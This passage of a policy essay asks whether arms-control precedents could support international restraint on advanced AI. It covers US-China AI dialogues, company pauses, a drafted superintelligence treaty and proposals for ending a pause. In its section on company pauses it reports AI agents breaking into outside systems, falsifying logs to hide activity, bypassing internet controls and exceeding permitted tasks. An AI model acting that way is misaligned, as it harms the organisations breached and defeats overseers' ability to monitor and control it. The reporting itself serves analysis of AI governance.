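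The scores also depend on hindsight. It is easier to judge that a weapon had little value once states have done without it for sixty years. American intelligence analysts did reach that judgement about orbital bombs in 1963, before the agreement. The judgement is less secure for heritable editing and geoengineering, because few people have yet had a strong reason to break the rules.

Neither the successes nor the failures are a random sample, and the successes are on the list because people remember them as restraint. The cases are also not independent, since the Outer Space Treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty, and Scharre and Lamberth find that successful agreements often build on earlier ones. The cases differ in kind as well. Only the first two were treaties between Cold War adversaries, and "few decisive parties" does not mean quite the same thing for laboratories as for nuclear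 powers.

A list of agreements also leaves out cases where governments held back without one. Governments have abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. Historians probably undercount such cases, because technologies that nobody built leave few traces and it is hard to tell afterwards whether a government gave one up out of caution, for lack of money or because it would not have worked.

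A better test would begin with proposals for restraint, including those that never reached a conference, and score each one before looking at the outcome. Vaynman's 225 agreements would be a useful start, but they cover only the proposals that led to a signed agreement.

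## What have rival states and companies agreed about AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The companies that build the most capable models have temporarily halted parts of their own work and signed voluntary promises with the White House. Apart from those halts, no arrangement known by late November 2026 forbids or postpones building more capable AI.

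### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as their presidents had agreed the year before. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, lists technical risks and global governance among the subjects. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary included the same point, and state television repeated it in October 2026.

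This is the best documented of their understandings on AI because the two sides' texts match. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center called it the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries. That is a slight overstatement, since their presidents promised in 1998 not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's countries.

Both sides gave up very little by making the promise. The United States had adopted much the same rule in its own nuclear policy in 2022, and a leader who let software launch missiles would lose control of a war whatever the rival did. Neither side can check whether the other is complying, but neither has much reason to cheat. The narrow wording also still allows software to detect an apparent attack, estimate how likely it is to be real and recommend a response, and a president with only minutes to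 decide might have little else to go on.

### One dialogue, two descriptions

After President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They settled the details when Xi came to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts:

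| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

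The US and Chinese accounts agree in substance but use different terms. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term. On 29 September Trump signed an order requiring the US government to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

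The new name could complicate later negotiations. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field, and some of them want to ban such systems. In American official language the word now covers ordinary chatbots too, so a government that wanted to ban only the far more capable systems would have to define them some other way.

Neither text specifies what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government-funded broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more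 warnings, and each might reveal something about a company's models or a government's defences. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal. According to CCTV, OpenAI noticed only in August, when it reviewed its records, and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, a direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped for most of that time. Triolo therefore thinks the United States and China first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents.

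Officials and commentators often compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was an encrypted telegraph link between Washington and Moscow that opened in August 1963. The link helped the superpowers avoid misunderstandings but did not limit any weapon. It is unclear whether the new channel works yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said in early October that he understood it was operating. More than a month later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report.

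Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was a way to protect both countries from the risks of AI and to prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik's summary of his remarks mentions no limit on development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

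### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several versions of the agreement from that interview. In one, the rule covers "any military decisions", while in another "no major military operation" may begin without human involvement.

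The strict version would affect defensive guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would be too slow. The looser one might leave out a drone that picks its own target in a small raid. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 statement. An officer who approves a plan written by a machine is involved in it but may not control it.

The CCTV report, citing CNN, describes an intelligence analyst whose chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the analyst's report again and stopped them. People were involved throughout and still nearly acted on the chatbot's mistake, so human involvement guarantees little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which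 decisions humans must make.

Beijing has not described the understanding in the same way. Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it always stays "under human control", according to the Xinhua account cited in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The longer summary in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* includes the same general principle but no rule about military operations. A wish to keep AI under control is much vaguer than a promise about how to start a battle, though Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Xi's words and Bessent's as if they confirmed each other.

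No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The declaration on nuclear risks that Trump and Xi issued with Putin the same day also covers oil supplies and United Nations reform, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*.

Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits on AI but had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*). Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails, the two of us", without saying what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*). The two leaders may well have agreed on something, but for now the only evidence of a military rule is one American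 official's memory of a conversation.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would stifle AI. He called the technology almost completely good, with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. He sees AI as a race, and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

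China's government talks more about safety, but it has not asked for a slower pace in these exchanges. Its foreign ministry spokesperson said in May that the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", naming development first. Beijing has objected more openly to others slowing it down. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and barriers that disrupt the supply of technology. These objections were clearly aimed at American chip controls.

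Those controls are the only government measure meant to delay a rival's progress, and they are not part of any agreement. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The most powerful chip China may buy is Nvidia's H200, which requires a licence. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, and Trump conceded that China would make chips itself if it could not buy them.

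Each side therefore has its own reason to refuse a pause. The United States leads and does not want to give rivals time to catch up. China, in McGuire's view, is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and a freeze would keep it in second place. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage. Both governments can accept a hotline because it leaves their positions in the race unchanged.

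### Appeals from scientists and employees

People outside government have asked for much more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause for at least six months any training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading laboratory paused in response.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Their examples included giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without human approval, but they left governments to choose the list. A month before that deadline, the closest official equivalent was the 2024 nuclear statement, which predated the appeal.

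A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* asking for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Like the biodiversity convention's decision on geoengineering, the proposed ban is a moratorium with two conditions and nobody named to judge whether they have been met. Some researchers have also drafted treaties.

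Calls for restraint have since come from inside the industry and from Congress. Employees published a letter on the pace of development in July 2026. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, neither of which Wang asked for in the passages VOA quotes.

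### What the companies halted

The companies' own pauses followed accidents. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. On 30 July Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

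Both companies then suspended some work, much of it reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI describes its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company and date | What it halted | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | By the company's own decision |
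| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and reinforcement learning on riskier tasks | Several weeks for the riskier training | By the company's own decision |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they operate software tools | No end date announced | To resume once OpenAI was confident it had added enough safeguards |

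OpenAI announced the September pause after an agent in training got around controls on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

These pauses were a real sacrifice for companies in a race, but each one covered only the company that declared it, and that company alone decided when to end it. The companies paused to fix security failures, not to keep AI at its existing level. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run.

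A coordinated slowdown has been proposed but not agreed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

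The firm commitments therefore concerned evaluators, who can report a danger but do not by themselves slow anyone down. Competitors that agreed to slow down together could also violate American competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Anthropic had become warier of pausing alone. In February it dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

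On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

### The legal form of each arrangement

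| Arrangement | Form | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Political commitment, in both governments' accounts | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment, in parallel official texts | Nothing; it provides for talks and warnings |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Oral, known from the American side | Starting major military operations without a human |
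| Appeals of 2025 and 2026 | Requests with no legal force | Nothing by themselves |
| Company pauses, 2026 | Voluntary suspensions by single companies | Parts of each company's own work |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed but voluntary | Nothing; it provides for controls and audits |

The companies came closest to a shared promise on development in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below certain thresholds. On paper, this is a conditional moratorium that includes both American and Chinese companies. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and the promise is not legally binding.

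The only treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Biden administration signed it, but China took no part in negotiating it. The convention requires each party to consider whether it needs "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides for itself, and the requirement concerns uses of AI rather than how capable it becomes. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

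## Which lessons carry over to AI?

An agreement to stop developers from building more capable AI would require far more of rivals than any of the five successful restraints did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one possible treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on superintelligence and halt the training that might lead to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit for which Grace had studied the Asilomar conference, published it in November 2025.

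### The eight conditions applied to AI

The condition that best separated success from failure was that the parties gave up little of present value. A halt to more capable AI does not meet this condition, because companies sell general-purpose models, armed forces use them, and both expect the next models to be worth more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Nobody would have to give up superintelligence, which does not exist, but expected benefits can also block an agreement. The main space powers rejected the Moon Agreement over mining that had not begun. Of the eleven earlier cases, only the Baruch Plan did as badly on this condition.

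Governments could still act before anyone builds superintelligence, but companies and armies already depend on its forerunners. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the draft treaty would allow. They had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of these, and copies can't be recalled. Antarctica and space were easier to regulate because there was nothing to remove.

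Many researchers think AI could cause a loss that everyone would share. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments have not adopted that view. The United States and China both say that people must stay in control of AI, but neither treats the race itself as the danger. A halt might attract more supporters for other reasons, since it would also slow job losses and the spread of dangerous capabilities to terrorists. Supporters would then agree on the halt without agreeing on why, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement.

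A treaty would find it hard to draw a line at superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, because nobody could safely test for that ability. The draft therefore sets its practical limits on training compute, which engineers can estimate before they start. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training. The naval treaties between the world wars used a similar proxy when they limited ships by tonnage.

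Rivals could partly verify an agreement on AI. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see the power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also have to see what the chips were doing, which could expose commercial and military secrets. This puts AI in or near what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a technology has many uses that outsiders cannot easily tell apart. Chips that could securely report their own use might remove some of the difficulty, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they are two to five years away.

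Few parties would have to agree to a pause at first. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, while a joint pause might last a couple of years before a third country caught up. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. This advantage will shrink as China builds its own supply.

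An AI agreement could leave some disputes unresolved. Countries could postpone superintelligence without deciding whether it would be good in the end. Taiwan's status need not block a deal either, because Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The contest for leadership in AI is harder to set aside. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty preserved every territorial claim as it stood, but a limit on AI training would take away the leader's lead and might deny the follower a chance to overtake.

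Governments can write a right of review or withdrawal into any treaty. With AI, they would also have to decide when development could safely resume, and nobody has a good answer to that yet.

Several of these conditions affect one another, as Coe and Vaynman's inequality shows. In the earlier example a cheater gained 5 from getting the weapon, the deal was worth 2, and satellites had to catch about 31 per cent of failed attempts. If a government instead thinks the first to build superintelligence will win everything, and the gain is therefore 20, the temptation to cheat rises from 0.8 to 3.5. The penalty is only 1.8 even if detection is certain, so no inspection system could make the deal hold. If both governments also came to fear that the race might end in catastrophe, and so valued the deal at 10, catching 24 per cent of failed attempts would be enough. Judging by this example, though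 its numbers are invented, a halt depends more on shared fear than on better inspectors. Fear did not separate the earlier successes from the failures, but the prize for cheating was smaller in all of those successes.

### What the draft treaty would do

The draft has fifteen articles. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, with a technical body to carry out the details. The rules on training depend on size:

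| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other runs above 10²² FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site both approve in writing, using listed techniques only |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than about a third of the computing power that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. They set the limit that low because nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous.

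The rules on chips follow from these limits. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 would pass the second limit in under three hours. The draft requires owners to put any group of more than sixteen in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep the chips and go on running existing models. Members could buy chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty, which gives governments a reason to join. Wasil and colleagues find a milder version of this incentive in the nuclear and chemical agreements, which help members with peaceful uses.

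Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article of their proposed AI agreement. The 1922 naval treaty made governments scrap warships, so states have accepted limits below what they already had. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The proposed chip inspections are modeled on the monitoring of missile factories under the INF Treaty, and the promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that a mechanism is feasible, not that it would work. The naval treaty, for example, ended after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw.

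The draft models its surprise inspections of suspected sites on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but makes them easier to block. Under the convention, an accused state cannot refuse an inspection, and the executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. The draft requires its own Executive Council to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Each would still have spies, satellites and inspectors in declared facilities, but the most important cheating would take place at undeclared sites.

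Updating the limits would also require unanimity. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, also works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia used that rule to impede updates to the control lists.

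As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities used to build superintelligence, and the others would promise not to treat this as aggression. The precedents are attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine Beijing agreeing in advance to tolerate an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or Washington the reverse. Baruch's insistence in 1946 that no country be able to veto punishment raised the same problem.

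### When training gets cheaper

The main technical objection to limits on compute is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval and which sixteen chips could finish in a week, could match what a run of 10²⁴ achieves when the treaty starts. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold.

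One response is to keep lowering the compute limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts should do this regularly, guided by broad tests of ability. When a model matched an earlier one with less compute, the panel would lower the limit. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would mean monitoring more people. If the trend continued, the limit would eventually reach ordinary home computers.

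Article VIII of the MIRI draft is meant to stop progress in general-purpose AI. It would ban or control research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites. Without the last restriction, a developer could split a banned run into small pieces and stay within the treaty's wording. The Soviet Union similarly stayed within the wording of the Outer Space Treaty by building a missile that left orbit before completing a circuit. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors would check permitted medium-sized runs for signs of banned research.

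Restricting AI research makes sense because a cap on compute cannot last if methods keep improving. But outsiders can partly check a compute cap, and they mostly could not check the rule that replaced it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview these researchers, follow their careers, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Researchers who lost their work might need other jobs. A centre founded in 1994 is a precedent, as it employed former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects.

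The Soviet Union hid the scale of its enormous biological weapons programme for about sixteen years. Scher and colleagues concede that a project to find a more efficient AI training method might need only a few people with ordinary computers. They also cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits on their work, but those biologists postponed some experiments for a few months, while a ban on such AI research could end careers.

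Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously speed up AI research enough for governments to restrict their use. That judgement may already be out of date. If it is, inspectors would have to check what models were being asked to do, which is much harder than detecting a large training run.

### How a pause would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift its restrictions once safety research had succeeded for years, experts agreed that its methods worked, and a cautious global project was ready to take over development. They leave the details to later negotiation.

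The workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines nine arms control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of the nine sets criteria for ending the treaty. They deal mainly with states that want to leave before the goal has been reached. The Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, which Finke did not survey, have no such criteria either. The clearest precedents for stating when a restraint should end are two non-binding texts, the biologists' letter of 1974 and the geoengineering decision of 2010.

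Finke wants conditions for ending a pause that measure the danger accurately, that every party can verify, that leave governments enough freedom, and that have worked before. No single condition does all this. A fixed term is easy to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend it preparing to race again. Progress in safety research is a better measure, but governments might not trust the experts who judged it. Finke also considers ending a pause if there have been no serious accidents, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause one deliberately, and a good record under restrictions would prove little about what would happen without them.

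Finke therefore recommends putting off the hardest decision. Governments would limit training compute for five years and immediately set up a body to propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe harm to society. If governments had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred, such as an outsider catching up. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading-edge data centre.

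Finke's plan would provide a date for a decision and a body to propose conditions, both of which the "until" clause on geoengineering lacks. The geoengineering decision stays in place during a deadlock because nobody has to renew it, but under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume development could refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out.

If superintelligence would be irreversible, a pause on building it should stay in place when the parties deadlock over ending it. But a government would be less willing to begin a pause it feared it could never end. The Antarctic mining ban offers a compromise. It stays in force during a deadlock, but states can withdraw after a delay if a large majority has voted to lift the ban and the change has not taken effect. Because this procedure depends on a majority vote, it suits the ban's 29 voting parties better than it would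 suit two.

The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before it left, and it could still be attacked afterwards. A great power would probably refuse to sign such a clause, or ignore it when it wanted to leave. Finke's four-month notice period may be too lenient, because a country with 100,000 chips in place could exceed the draft's training limit on its first day outside the agreement. Any notice period would help only if inspectors could stay until it ended.

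### Are the old agreements a fair comparison?

Some critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. A bomb is a weapon, but AI has uses throughout the economy. Uranium is radioactive and hard to enrich, while anyone can copy a model. Governments controlled early nuclear research, whereas private companies lead in AI, and the technology changes faster than treaties can. Governments also agreed more about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima than they do about the danger of AI. Much of this criticism is about proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

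*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sets out these objections. Hatz accepts the differences but defends the comparison, because many of its uses do not require the technologies to be alike. Researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, as in a proposal that rivals deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The Baruch Plan is a warning that other countries will distrust a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Even failed proposals for international control of nuclear technology make it easier to discuss bold proposals for AI now.

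This defence works for warnings and ideas. It helps less when someone wants to show that a particular agreement is feasible, as Scher and colleagues do with their precedents, because the differences then matter a great deal. An inspector could identify a banned type of missile by examining it from outside, but an inspector of a training run may need to read the code. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the 43 works probably over-represent people who already found the comparison useful.

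Others prefer the Outer Space Treaty as a model. In her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, presents the treaty as an example of political leaders choosing a peaceful course for a new technology during the Cold War. Scher and colleagues also see a practical advantage in it. Governments have never amended the treaty but have negotiated new ones as problems arose, and they could do the same with AI.

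The Outer Space Treaty is a good model for a narrow rule but a poor one for a halt. The superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither much wanted to do, but they continued to develop rockets. A comparable agreement on AI would forbid particular uses and leave developers free to improve the technology.

### Narrower steps that resemble the successes

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept their whole treaty now, so they sketch stages that could lead to it. The table uses the same eight conditions as before to score the full halt, four steps drawn from their proposals, and a higher cap on training that they do not propose.

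| Step | Little value lost | Early action | Shared loss | Clear line | Safe checks | Few parties | Dispute left open | Review or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to more capable AI | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Present | Partly | Partly |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Absent | Partly | Present | Present |
| Notice of large training runs | Present | Partly | Partly | Present | Partly | Present | Present | Present |
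| No release of models that help make biological weapons | Partly | Partly | Present | Partly | Present | Partly | Present | Present |
| No first use of AI cyberattacks on vital services | Partly | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Partly | Present | Present |
| Training cap above today's largest models | Partly | Present | Partly | Present | Partly | Present | Partly | Present |

The strongest candidate is a treaty binding the United States and China to their promise that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the ban on bombs in orbit, the promise gives up something neither side wants, and it could follow the same path from a political statement in 1963 to a treaty in 1967. Russia, Britain and France would be the obvious next parties. The lack of verification would matter little, because neither side has much reason to cheat. The treaty could also settle how far software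 may advise the people who decide, which the promise leaves open.

Governments could also give each other notice of very large training runs and say where their biggest data centres are. The Antarctic Treaty requires similar notice of expeditions and stations. Scher and colleagues propose yearly, confidential data-centre disclosures that don't reveal how the models work. Giving notice would not restrain anyone, but it would give officials practice in counting compute before anything depended on the count. It would carry more risk than in Antarctica, where the superpowers had few secrets, because a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Starting with the largest sites would reduce that risk, since rival intelligence agencies probably know where they are.

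The case from irreversibility is strongest for an agreement not to publish the weights of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can release a model later but can never take it back, so the option-value argument applies directly. Terrorists with such a model would threaten both countries, and a release is public, so a violation would be easy to see. Deciding which models are dangerous enough to cover would be difficult, because tests can miss abilities that users later find. The agreement would also put companies that compete by giving their models away at some disadvantage, and one developer outside it could defeat it, as one careless laboratory could have defeated the 1974 moratorium. It is still worth trying if governments first agree on common tests.

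A promise not to be the first to use AI in attacks on power grids, hospitals or banks fits the conditions poorly, despite its appeal. States already break into each other's networks, victims often cannot prove who attacked them, and it is unclear how much use of AI would make a cyberattack a forbidden one. Similar problems caused the superpowers' talks on anti-satellite weapons to fail. A political declaration would do no harm, but a treaty on this subject should not come first.

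A cap on training, set above the largest run yet attempted, is the only one of these narrower steps that would limit how capable AI becomes. Nobody would have to stop current work, but the cap would become a serious constraint as developers approached it. Rivals might then abandon it, as the Soviet Union abandoned the test halt in 1961. It would also allow more capable AI every year as training became more efficient, and Scher and colleagues would object that the dangerous level may lie below it. A cap of this kind is worth negotiating only if it comes with monitoring of the largest data centres and a review scheduled well before anyone expects to reach it.
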